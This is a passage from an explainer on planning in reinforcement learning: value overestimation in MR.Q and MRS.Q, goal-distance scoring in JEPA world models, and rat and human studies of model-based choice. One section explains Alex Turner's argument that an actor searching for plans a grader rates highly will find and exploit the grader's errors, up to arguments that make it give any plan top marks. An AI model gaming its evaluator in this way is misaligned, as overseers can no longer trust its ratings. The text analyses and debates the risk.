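MRS.Q had the highest average on three of the four benchmarks, though its lead was clear only on HumanoidBench with hands. On DeepMind Control, it scored below both BMPC and the original MR.Q, which does not search. There, MRS.Q was better than MR.Q at making a humanoid walk (833 points against 662) but worse at a hard task that involves turning an object with a finger (757 against 950). Chang and colleagues suggest that the minimum helps less on this benchmark because rewards are frequent and a fall does not end the attempt.

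The researchers also changed one part of MRS.Q at a time and recorded how much its score moved:

| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 value functions | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| 5 value functions | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 20 value functions | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Minimum of a random pair | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
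| Average instead of minimum when scoring plans | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

The last row is the most direct evidence that the planner itself picks out overrated plans, because only the scoring of plans changed while the training targets still used the minimum. Using the minimum of ten value functions also raised TD-MPC2's average on all four benchmarks, by 0.02 to 0.11.

Chang and colleagues doubt that imitating the planner is the best solution, because the planner's choices change quickly during training and give the policy an unstable target. BMPC's lead on DeepMind Control shows that imitation can still work well. *MODIP* (El Asri, Gratias-Quiquandon and colleagues, 2026) uses imitation for policies that first learn from demonstrations. It trains the policy on the actions the planner took, and its value updates use the value of the next state, so they don't depend on what the policy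 would do there. MODIP matched or beat TD-MPC2 on the tasks in the paper.

All this search is slow. Training on one running task took 10 hours for MR.Q, 16 hours for MR.Q with ten value functions, and 53 hours for MRS.Q. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the main benefit of a world model comes from the features an agent learns by training it. They compared MR.Q, which doesn't search, with Newt, a planning agent built to learn hundreds of tasks. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks.

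In four of these groups, they also tested an agent with neither search nor predictive features. MR.Q beat it in three, which supports their case for predictive features. But the simpler agent also matched or beat Newt in all four groups, so Newt's lower scores may have other causes. Most comparisons stopped after 10 million steps, while earlier tests of such agents typically ran for 100 million.

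### Turner's objection to searching for high ratings

In 2022 Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), gave a more general argument against agents that search for highly rated plans. Turner considered designs in which an "actor" proposes plans, a "grader" rates them, and the actor's only aim is a high rating. Suppose the designer wants diamonds and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. As with the robots' planner, the more plans the actor can consider, the more likely the grader is to have badly misjudged the top-rated plan.

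This is a strong form of what decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Turner argued that a simpler goal would not remove the problem, because a grader for planting flowers would also make mistakes, and a capable enough actor would find them.

To explain the alternative, Turner imagined two schoolchildren. The first cares about working hard, while the second cares only about plans that his mother would rate as hard work. If his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, she might give slightly better ratings to plans that involve him, so the second child starts spending time near the gym. A far more intelligent version of this child might find an argument that makes his mother give any plan the highest rating. The first child has no reason to look for such an argument, because it would not help him work hard.

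Turner accepted planning, including comparing a few options and choosing the one that seems best. A person who picks one of three research projects this way may overrate it slightly, but the mistake is unlikely to be disastrous. Turner objected to making a high rating the goal and then searching a huge range of plans for it. Turner proposed that an agent's learned values should instead guide which plans it thinks of and lead it to avoid lines of thought that are likely to fool it.

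Critics replied that this moves the problem elsewhere, because the values that guide the agent could also be slightly wrong, and a capable agent would then pursue the wrong goal. Considering only two or three plans does not make the agent safe either, because some earlier process must have selected those plans. Strong selection could have favoured bad plans, and an agent without strong selection is probably not very capable. On this view, one has to compare the risk of a fooled grader with the risk of wrong values.

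A critic also replied that for some problems an agent has to search in a world model, because it has no good behaviour to copy and can't practise enough. Fooling a grader would then resemble overfitting, and designers could limit it with a grader that accounts for its own uncertainty. The critic cited Go programs as agents that optimize safely because their reward is exact. But an exact reward does not guarantee an accurate value function, since KataGo has an exact reward and still misjudged rings of stones.

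Someone else pointed out that no search can fool a grader that gives 1 to a single specified plan and 0 to all others. Turner agreed and limited the claim to plans the designers could not have written themselves.

### How far the robot results support Turner

MR.Q's failure is a measured example of the process Turner described. The planner chose plans with high estimates, but those estimates were too high, and better average accuracy did not prevent the failure. MuZero's breadth-first search failed for a similar reason, even with a perfect simulator. Using the minimum to score plans improved results, which is also what we would expect if the planner had been choosing overrated plans.

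However, much of the overestimation came from training the value function for one policy while another controlled the robot. Turner's argument does not depend on this mismatch, and engineers can reduce it. Search also improved TD-MPC2 on most of the tasks in the comparison, and taking the lowest of ten value estimates was enough to make search useful for MR.Q on several benchmarks. The last result supports the critic who expected that allowing for uncertainty would help.

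Turner's prediction concerns much stronger search than TD-MPC2 uses. Its planner compares about 3,000 three-step plans and has no information about how its value function works. A planner that could analyze the value function might find plans that all ten networks overrate, and the minimum of their estimates would then also be too high. The robot experiments did not test such a planner.

The robots also had a correct reward to learn from. When a robot follows an overrated plan and falls, it receives less reward than predicted, and training can lower the estimate. In Turner's diamond example, the grader's rating is the actor's only standard of success. If the grader rates a bad plan highly, the actor receives no later signal that the plan was bad. Ten value functions trained on those ratings would not help, because they would all learn to predict the mistaken rating.

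## Planners given a goal: distance to the goal or probability of reaching it

The simulated robots learned from a reward that a programmer wrote for each task. It is often easier to show an agent the desired result, such as a photograph of a cube in the right place. The agent then has no rewards to add up along a rollout. Its world model predicts the state a plan would end in, and the plan's score depends on how that state compares with the goal.

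### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

Much of this work follows a proposal by Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun describes an agent that minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a reward. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module gives each state a number, which is low for good states. The actor adjusts the actions to lower the total cost, in a form of model predictive control. The cost of a state has two parts:

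C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which acts as a reward with the sign reversed. The designer fixes it, and it might include terms for a low battery, dangerous heat or a lack of human company. LeCun doesn't let learning change it because he wants to keep the agent from drifting toward bad behaviour. TC is the trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost and is therefore a value function with the sign reversed. Both are weighted sums, and a separate module adjusts the weights for the current task.

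To train the critic, the agent stores each state it meets along with the time and the intrinsic cost. It later retrieves a state from time τ and the cost from δ steps afterwards, and adjusts the critic to reduce

(IC(s_τ₊δ) − TC(s_τ))²

If a robot often fell soon after standing at the top of some stairs, the critic would learn to give that position a high cost, although standing there does no harm in itself.

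LeCun adds that a critic could instead predict the discounted sum of future costs. Four months earlier, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed the exact training method among the open problems. What the critic predicts affects how the agent should score a plan. LeCun's planner generally adds up C(s) over all the predicted states. If the critic predicted all future costs from each state, this sum would count the same later costs several times, whereas the usual score for a rollout adds the final-state value only once.

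### Distance in the model's own code

LeCun's proposed world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Like TD-MPC2, it has an encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers, or code, and a predictor that outputs the next code after an action. Both learn by predicting codes instead of images.

Most planners built on JEPA models leave out LeCun's intrinsic cost and critic. They encode a picture of the goal as z_g and give an N-step plan the cost

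‖ẑ_N − z_g‖²

where ẑ_N is the predicted final code and the bars denote straight-line distance. This formula or a similar one scores plans in DINO-WM, PLDM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel (LeWM), according to You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*. The score has no learned value function, so nothing in it stands for what happens after the rollout ends.

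Straight-line distance can mislead even when the agent measures it perfectly. Suppose a wall separates an agent from a goal 2 metres away, and the only doorway is 5 metres along the wall:

| Position | Straight-line distance to the goal | Walking distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 m | 10.2 m |
| Doorway | 5.1 m | 5.1 m |
| Goal | 0 m | 0 m |

Walking from the wall to the doorway halves the remaining journey but more than doubles the straight-line distance to the goal. A planner that scores plans by that distance, with rollouts that stop at the doorway, will keep the agent by the wall. A longer rollout could reach the goal, where the distance is 0, but only if the search happens to try a route through the doorway.

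Distances between codes can be even less reliable than distances on the floor. You et al. tested LeWM in a simple world of two rooms joined by a doorway. When the goal was 25 steps away in a recorded journey, the agent reached it in 91 per cent of attempts, but at 75 steps it did so in only 27 per cent. In the failures they examined, the agent got stuck in a region far from the goal where the distance between its code and the goal's was smaller than in the surrounding area.

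The researchers then placed the agent at every position on a grid and compared the cost with the length of the shortest path to the goal. In one example, the rank correlation between the two was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole space. Methods that look only at each code's nearest neighbours could still reconstruct the layout of the rooms, so the codes did contain the agent's position, but straight-line distance was the wrong way to extract it.

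You et al. therefore linked each code from the training data to its nearest neighbours and measured distance as the shortest path through these links. With the same world model, success at 75 steps rose to 95 per cent. The new distance also did better when a perfect simulator replaced the predictor, so it wasn't just making up for prediction errors. The original planner still did worse when given four times as many candidate plans.

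### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that even perfect prediction does not guarantee good distances. Suppose the agent's code is (0, 0) and two goals have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first goal is closer. Now multiply the first number in every code by 10. The predictor can divide that number by 10, make its usual prediction and multiply the first number of the result by 10. Its predictions are still exact, but the first goal is now 10 units away, while the second is still 2 units away.

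Training for prediction alone therefore doesn't determine which of these goals counts as closer. Kim (2026) makes the related point in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that a code can contain enough information to predict observations but omit differences that matter for choosing an action.

Ordinary distance is also the same in both directions, while the number of steps may not be. A robot might be able to drop off a ledge in one step but have no way to climb back up, so a symmetric distance would be wrong in at least one direction.

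### Teaching the code to count steps

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train the encoder so that distance matches a learned value. The agent pays a cost of 1 for every step it spends away from the goal g, and the value of a state is

V(s,g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖

where E is the encoder. Training reduces the TD error for this value, −1 + γV(s′,g) − V(s,g), with 0 in place of −1 at the goal. States many steps apart therefore tend to get codes that are far apart, even if their images look alike.

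The training data came from random movement, so ordinary TD learning would estimate how long it takes to reach the goal by moving randomly. To get closer to the value of acting well, Destrade and colleagues give positive errors much more weight than negative ones. If two equally common recorded moves from a state lead to estimates of −10 and −20, their average is −15, but weighting positive errors nine times as much gives a learned value of −11. This works when the agent can choose the better move. If chance decides between them, the learned value is too high, a bias the researchers acknowledge.

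The experiments used a room divided by a wall with a door, with small or large movements, and mazes whose layouts were not in the training data. They also tested a "quasi-distance", which can differ between the outward and return journeys.

| How the planner measures distance | Wall, small movements | Wall, large movements | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard JEPA | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Distance trained to match value | 63% | 94% | 49% |
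| Quasi-distance trained to match value | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The quasi-distance did best in all three settings, although its gain in the maze was only about seven of the 80 test cases. The encoder worked better when it learned from the value alone and the predictor was fitted afterwards. Training the encoder on both objectives at once lowered the quasi-distance's results to 61, 85 and 43 per cent.

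Distant goals remain difficult. A goal d steps away has a value of −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ), so one extra step changes the value by γᵈ. With γ = 0.99, this change is about 0.90 at ten steps but only 0.05 at three hundred. At that distance, small errors in the learned value can hide whether a step moves the agent toward the goal or away from it.

### Learning a score for an existing model

Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, leave LeWM, including its encoder, unchanged and train a small network to measure distance between its codes. They take three states from a recorded journey and train the network to place the first closer to the second than to the third. This teaches the network the order of events but not the exact number of steps between them. Average success across two navigation and two object-handling tasks rose from 32.7 to 63.0 per cent.

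Yu and Ye also applied the learned distance to every state in a rollout instead of just the last one or two. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, success fell from 63.3 to 4.0 per cent. The arm has to reach for the cube before moving it, and the scene may look no closer to the goal while it does. Penalizing the plan for each of these states discourages this necessary preparation. Scoring only the final state avoids the problem if the rollout is long enough to include the cube moving toward the goal, or if the learned distance decreases as the hand gets into position.

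Sommer and Schilling used temporal-difference learning to train a critic that estimates how many steps remain to the goal, then compared it with plain distance to the goal. Both versions used the same world model and sampling planner, which tried 9,000 rollouts per decision.

| Task | World model | Plain distance | Learned critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | LeWM | 13.3% | 73.0% |
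| Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | PLDM | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| Moving a cube, goal 100 steps away | LeWM | 58.0% | 77.7% |
| Reaching with a two-part arm | LeWM | 98.7% | 88.0% |

The cube results look less impressive given that doing nothing succeeds 45.3 per cent of the time. In the reaching task, the rollout is as long as the usual distance to the goal, so the planner can often compare the goal with a state very close to it. Plain distance is most reliable at such short range, and a learned critic may only add errors.

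The critic was still useful for reaching when Sommer and Schilling changed the planner. They trained a network to improve a plan in a few steps, using the critic's estimate and how that estimate changes when the actions change slightly. With nine rollouts per decision, this planner succeeded every time. The ordinary search may have done worse because, like the search added to MR.Q, it chose plans that the critic overrated.

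### From steps to the probability of success

An agent can also treat a goal as a reward. Suppose it receives 1 on reaching the goal, the episode then ends, and all other rewards are 0. If it arrives on step T, the return is γᵀ⁻¹, and if it never arrives, the return is 0. Averaging over everything that might happen gives

V(s) = P(T = 1) + γP(T = 2) + γ²P(T = 3) + …

Without discounting, this is the probability of ever reaching the goal, much like AlphaGo Zero's estimated chance of winning. With discounting, it is the probability of reaching the goal if each step that doesn't reach it has a probability 1 − γ of ending the attempt.

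The discount can change which plan is best. Suppose a safe route always arrives on step 50, while a risky one arrives on step 5 with probability 0.7 and otherwise never arrives. Without discounting, their values are 1 and 0.7. With γ = 0.99, they are 0.61 and 0.67, so the risky route scores higher. A discounted value is therefore not the probability of reaching the goal, which is still 0.7 for the risky route.

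This value is closely related to the cost per step that Destrade and colleagues used. If the agent pays 1 for each step until it arrives, its expected return is

V_cost(s) = −(1 − γV(s))/(1 − γ)

In the example, the safe route has a cost-based value of −39.5 and the risky one −33.4, so the two routes rank in the same order as they do by discounted probability of success. For any discount below 1, minimizing the discounted cost of the steps and maximizing the discounted probability of success lead to the same choices. They differ only without discounting, when the first counts the expected number of steps and the second ignores time. The equivalence holds for exact values, but learned estimates can still rank plans differently.

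An agent that has to reach many goals can learn one value function V(s,g) for all of them. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) points out that in continuous spaces an agent almost never reaches an exact target, so a simple learning method would have no reward to learn from. But every trajectory contains information about how to reach the states it visits, whatever the agent's goal was. The paper's learning rules use this information, so an intermediate state can gain value for many possible goals before the agent has received any external reward.

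Blier and colleagues also note that knowing the best value for each goal separately does not tell an agent how to act when several states have rewards at once. If a robot has to visit both the kitchen and the office, the best route to either one may be a poor start to a trip that includes both.

### γ-models: predicting a state at a random future time

A one-step model predicts the next state and includes no reward, while a value function sums up the long-term future but is tied to a particular reward. *γ-Models*, by Janner, Mordatch and Levine, introduced a predictor that lies between the two. A γ-model outputs a possible future state without specifying when it occurs. The state comes from the next step with probability 1 − γ, from the one after with probability γ(1 − γ), and so on. At γ = 0 this is an ordinary one-step model, and at γ = 0.9 the prediction is on average ten steps ahead.

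The model learns by a form of TD. After a move from s to s′, its training target is s′ itself with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a state that the model predicts from s′. The second part plays the same role as γV(s′) in an ordinary TD update, but here it is a whole distribution of states instead of one number. The agent can then compute the value of an action as

Q(s,a) = (average reward of the predicted states)/(1 − γ)

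Suppose γ = 0.9 and 30 of 100 predicted states are in a room where each step earns a reward of 1. The action is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. If the reward moves to a room that contains 50 of the predicted states, the value becomes 5 without retraining. However, the predictions are still based on the old policy, as TD-Gammon's probabilities are after a change in payoffs. This idea extends the successor representation, an older way of predicting future visits, to continuous states.

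If an agent reaches its goal at step T and stays there, the share of predicted states at the goal equals γᵀ⁻¹ averaged over all outcomes, which is the discounted probability of success. A γ-model could therefore score any goal by counting the predictions that land there.

Models that predict further ahead in one step still make errors, but the errors come from a different source. With a discount of 0.99, a one-step model needs a rollout of 299 steps to cover 95 per cent of the weight given to the future, and errors build up during the rollout. A γ-model with the same discount needs only one prediction, but it is trained partly on its own earlier predictions, so errors can build up during training instead. Janner and colleagues show how an agent can compromise between the two by chaining several predictions from a model with a smaller γ and adding a learned value at the end.

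### Plans and partial solutions in words

*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Vision Language World Model (VLWM). Unlike a JEPA model, whose codes people can't read, VLWM describes future states in ordinary language. Given a video and a goal, such as cooking eggs with tomatoes, it generates a list of actions, each followed by its effects, such as the pan being hot. VLWM has a faster mode that generates one plan and a slower mode that generates several. In the slower mode, a second language model, the critic, scores each plan, and the agent picks the one with the lowest score.

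Chen and colleagues train the critic on comparisons. They take part of a plan from an instructional video and add either the correct next steps or steps from an unrelated task. The critic learns to give the correct continuation a lower cost than the unrelated one. It also learns to give the same steps a higher cost when they are shuffled. The cost therefore ranks plans but isn't a probability of success, and training doesn't test whether a plan would work if someone carried it out.

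To test the critic, the researchers added irrelevant steps to the end of complete plans and checked whether the critic assigned the lowest cost at the point where the task was finished. It did so for 96.9 per cent of plans in the same format as the training data, compared with 67.3 per cent for the best existing language model they tried. Leaving out the descriptions of states lowered the critic's result to 88.1 per cent, so the predicted states evidently help. On plans from other collections, which listed only actions, the critic scored 50.0 per cent and the best alternative 49.3, so much of its advantage disappears on unfamiliar plans.

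People also compared the plans in pairs. VLWM's lowest-cost plans received an Elo rating of 1261, ahead of 1099 for Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model. Chen and colleagues report a 27 per cent improvement over VLWM's fast mode, which they list at 992. Elsewhere, however, they describe the plans rated 992 as those to which the critic assigned the highest cost. If that description is right, the comparison shows that people tend to prefer plans to which the critic assigns a lower cost, but it does not show how much searching improves on writing a single plan.

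In mathematics, a checker can supply the missing measure of success by scoring a correct final answer 1 and a wrong one 0. The undiscounted value of a half-written solution is then the chance that it will end correctly. VinePPO, a method for training language models that Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues presented in 2025, estimates this chance by having the model finish the solution several times. If six of nine attempts are correct, the estimated value is 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.16. Nine attempts are therefore too few to distinguish a value of 0.6 from one of 0.7.

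VinePPO uses these estimates to train the model rather than to choose a plan while answering, but a planner could score partial solutions the same way. It would need no learned world model, because the result of adding a sentence to a text is known exactly. The uncertainty comes from what the language model will write next, so a sound approach scores badly if the model usually makes a mistake later. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that learned value networks, the usual alternative, were barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps.

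### What success at many goals requires

An agent that learns a value for every goal must also have a world model in its policy if it is good enough at sufficiently varied goals, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models*. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out approximately how its environment behaves.

For example, suppose the delivery robot will try its door, which is open with probability 0.6, 100 times. Its first action is to bet on whether the door will be open more than k times, and its goal is to bet correctly. A capable robot bets on "more" when k is 30 and on "not more" when k is 90. An observer who varies k finds that the bet changes at about 60, and can infer that the door is open with a probability of about 0.6.

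The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from one another. The probabilities must stay the same over time, and the agent must have at least two actions. The agent takes a goal as an input and chooses its actions without randomness. Its goals can consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in a recovered transition probability P is then at most

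√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.23 for goals with 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals with 101. If P is 0.001, the limit at 101 sub-goals is about 0.005, five times P, so an agent can satisfy the conditions without having learned how often such a rare event happens.

Agents that only pursue immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for goals one step ahead puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities. They also tested agents that broke the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals. They could still recover an accurate model of a random 20-state environment if the agents did well on average at long sequences of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and can't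 observe everything, and requires them to handle fewer goals.

The theorem does not determine how the agent scores its plans. Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent could store a success probability for every combination of state, action and goal, and always take the action with the highest probability. An observer could then recover the door's probability from the agent's choices, even though the agent never simulates anything.

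The theorem also doesn't show what an agent values, because the observer supplies the goals. Inferring an agent's own goal from its behaviour is a different problem, and the usual methods for it need a model of the environment first. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent trained on one fixed reward, such as TD-Gammon, because nobody can give it a different goal and see what it does.

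## Rats and people: stored value and value worked out from a model

Researchers can read a program's code to see whether it scores plans with a world model, but they have to infer this from an animal's behavior. They usually change what an outcome is worth to the animal, without letting it repeat the steps that lead there, and then watch what it chooses. If the animal relies on stored TD values, its first choice should stay the same, because a TD update changes a state's value only when the animal passes through that state. If it works out the consequences with a model, its first choice should change at once. Neuroscientists call the first kind of scoring model-free and the second model-based.

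The delivery robot failed a test of this kind when it kept using its old values after the penalty per step rose, but rats sometimes do better.

### Devaluing a food

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. The researchers then removed the lever and gave the rats injections that made them ill, some after eating the earned pellets and others after eating the free ones. When the researchers returned the lever, the rats that had become averse to the earned pellets pressed it less than the others.

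No food arrived during this test. If it had, a TD update could have lowered the stored value of pressing, because pressing would have led to something the rats now disliked. Without that experience, the rats had to combine what they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

Longer training removed the effect. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested that the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. A model makes good use of a few experiences, but simulating with it adds errors. Stored values start out poor and improve with practice, so the brain would shift from the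 model to stored values as training goes on.

Brain damage can separate the two kinds of behaviour. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, do not adjust to devaluation even after short training. Rats with damage to a neighbouring part still adjust after long training. The effect of long training is harder to find in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five experiments had failed to produce it.

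### A salt signal that rats had always avoided

In a devaluation experiment, the rats learn from experience that the food has become bad. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) instead tested whether an outcome can gain value before the animal has ever enjoyed it.

The researchers trained 12 rats to associate a metal lever with salty water. The lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a solution about three times as salty as seawater flowed through a tube into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing. Pressing the levers did not change what the rats received. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

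The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the sugar lever and the third lever didn't change, so the drugs had not just made them more active overall.

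Later that day the rats got the salty water again, and their mouth movements showed that they now mostly liked it. The lever was already attractive to them, and tasting the water did not make it more so. Five days later, with their salt levels back to normal, the rats had lost most of their interest in the lever.

A single stored TD value can't produce this result. Every pairing had lowered the value of the salt lever, and that value could not have risen until the rats tasted salt in their new state.

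A world model might not have been enough either. Robinson and Berridge point to earlier experiments in which rats that had learned an action for obtaining salt did not use it when they first became short of salt. They worked for salt only after tasting it in that state. A planner would behave this way if it correctly predicted the taste of salt but scored it from memory as disgusting. To choose well, it would also have to recompute the reward from the body's current state. Robinson and Berridge think their own rats succeeded because the lever was a distinct signal for salt that could itself become attractive.

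### What the value function needs as input

Adding the body's salt level to the value function's inputs isn't enough to fix the TD account. The rats' salt level was normal throughout training, so training gave the value function no information about how a shortage should affect value. It could have learned a value of −1 for the salt lever and put no weight on the salt level. The lever would then still be worth −1 to a rat that was short of salt.

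Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed that bodily state changes a learned value at the moment the animal meets the signal. Robinson and Berridge apply a version in which the immediate part of the value is

r + log κ

where r is the learned value and κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain and body. During training κ = 1, so log κ = 0 and the learned value stays as it is. If r = −1 and a salt shortage raises κ to 7.4, the value becomes −1 + 2 = +1.

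If the same κ applied to every lever, however, the lever that signalled nothing would also have gained 2 points, but the rats ignored it. The change must be specific to signals for salt, so the rats must have remembered that one lever meant salt, not only that it meant something unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge accept this and describe the memory as a kind of model that holds a sensation but no record of past pleasure.

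Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, show how such a memory could work without any simulation. Their agent learns a separate value Vᵢ for each kind of reward, such as salt, sugar or water, using an ordinary TD update for each. When it has to choose, it weights these values by its current needs mᵢ:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

The need for salt could be the difference between the body's ideal salt level and its present one. That number is negative when there is too much salt and positive when there is too little, so it is correct even the first time the animal runs short. Suppose the need for salt rises from −1 to +1 and the need for sugar stays at 1:

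| Lever | Expected salt | Expected sugar | Value normally | Value when short of salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Third lever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Robinson and Berridge found this pattern for all three levers. TD-Gammon could adapt to new payoffs in the same way. The salt experiment is therefore strong evidence against a single stored total, but it doesn't show that rats imagine what will happen next.

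An agent with separate values for different kinds of reward can adapt only to changes in the kinds it already tracks. Adams and Dickinson's rats lowered the value of one food but not the other, so a single value for food in general would not have been enough. Millidge and colleagues suggest that a few basic kinds of reward are built in and that the brain may learn others.

### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game that seventeen people each played for 201 rounds. In each round, players first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own coloured screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 per cent of the time. On the coloured screen they chose again between two options, each of which might pay money. The chances of payment drifted slowly between 25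 and 75 per cent, so the players had to keep learning.

Suppose a player chooses symbol A, lands on the pink screen, which usually follows symbol B, and wins. If the player uses stored values that depend on the final reward, A becomes more attractive because a win followed it. A player with a model concludes that the pink screen is now more valuable and that B is the better way to reach it. For this second player, if the win raises the pink screen's value by 0.1, A gains 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and B gains 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

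| What happened in the last round | Choice predicted by stored values | Choice predicted by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Same symbol | Same symbol |
| Usual screen, no win | Other symbol | Other symbol |
| Unusual screen, win | Same symbol | Other symbol |
| Unusual screen, no win | Other symbol | Same symbol |

The players' choices showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, but the effect also depended on whether they had reached the usual screen. When estimated separately for each person, the effect of winning was clearly positive in 14 of the 17, and its dependence on the screen, which suggests use of a model, was clear in 10.

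Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that scores each symbol as

w × (value from the model) + (1 − w) × (stored value)

The median w was 0.39, so stored values had somewhat more influence than values worked out from the model. The fit also suggested that players updated the stored value of the first choice partly from the value of the coloured screen and partly from the final payment, as TD(λ) does for λ between 0 and 1.

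Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that activity in the lower part of the striatum fitted best with errors from a mixture of both kinds of value. Many researchers had assumed that it reflects the errors of a purely model-free learner. The model contributed more to the mixture in people who planned more. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain may use its model to train its stored values, which would be a form of background planning. In *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors*, Feher da Silva and colleagues (2023) argue that flaws in the earlier analyses probably produced the combined signal. In their own analysis, they found no model-free errors in that region.

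### Planning with the wrong model

It is also uncertain whether people's choices really mix the two methods. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue that many players plan, but with a mistaken idea of how the task works. When they replaced the abstract instructions with a story about magic carpets or spaceships that explained the unusual transitions, players relied much more on a model. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), they report a median w of 0.76 for one story and 0.79 for the other, from a total of 45 people, compared with 0.27 in an earlier study of 206 people given abstract instructions.

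They also simulated agents that had no stored action values but planned with a wrong model. One learned four times as fast after a usual transition as after an unusual one, as a person might if they dismissed unusual transitions as flukes. Suppose a win after a usual transition makes this agent 20 percentage points more likely to repeat its choice, while a win after an unusual one makes it 5 points less likely. Averaged over the two, winning raises repetition by 7.5 points. Under the standard analysis, this increase would count as evidence of stored values, which the agent doesn't have.

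In *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023) repeated the magic-carpet experiment with 59 people. The better instructions strengthened planning, but winning still made people more likely to repeat a choice. This effect was larger in another group of 59, for whom each option always appeared in the same place on the screen and so required the same movement. Excluding people who had misunderstood the instructions made no meaningful difference. These results favour a real habit-like influence, though a smaller one than the original experiment suggested.

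Even a clear tendency to repeat rewarded choices might come from something other than model-free learning. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines people who plan over whole sequences of actions. Someone who treats "left, then right" as a single action will repeat "left" after a win, whichever screen appeared in between, and will therefore look model-free.

Players also have little reason to plan. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated the original task and found that planning earned no more than relying on stored values. People may therefore have a correct model and not bother to use it. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* found from players' computer-mouse movements that they often knew which screen was coming but ignored this when making their first choice. Held, Lesage and colleagues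 (2025), in *When models matter*, argue that people adjust how much they plan to the demands of the task. There is therefore no reason to expect the weight of 0.39, which describes one group on one task, to hold elsewhere.

### The successor representation

An agent can also store part of the calculation and leave the rest for the moment of choice. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, in which an agent stores how often it expects to visit each state in the future. Let M(s,s′) be the expected number of visits to state s′ after starting in s and following the current policy, with later visits discounted. The value of s is then

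V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s,s′)R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward the agent now expects in s′. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that the agent can learn M by TD, much as it learns ordinary values. Each state visited counts as a "reward" of 1 for that state, and the agent keeps a separate total for every state.

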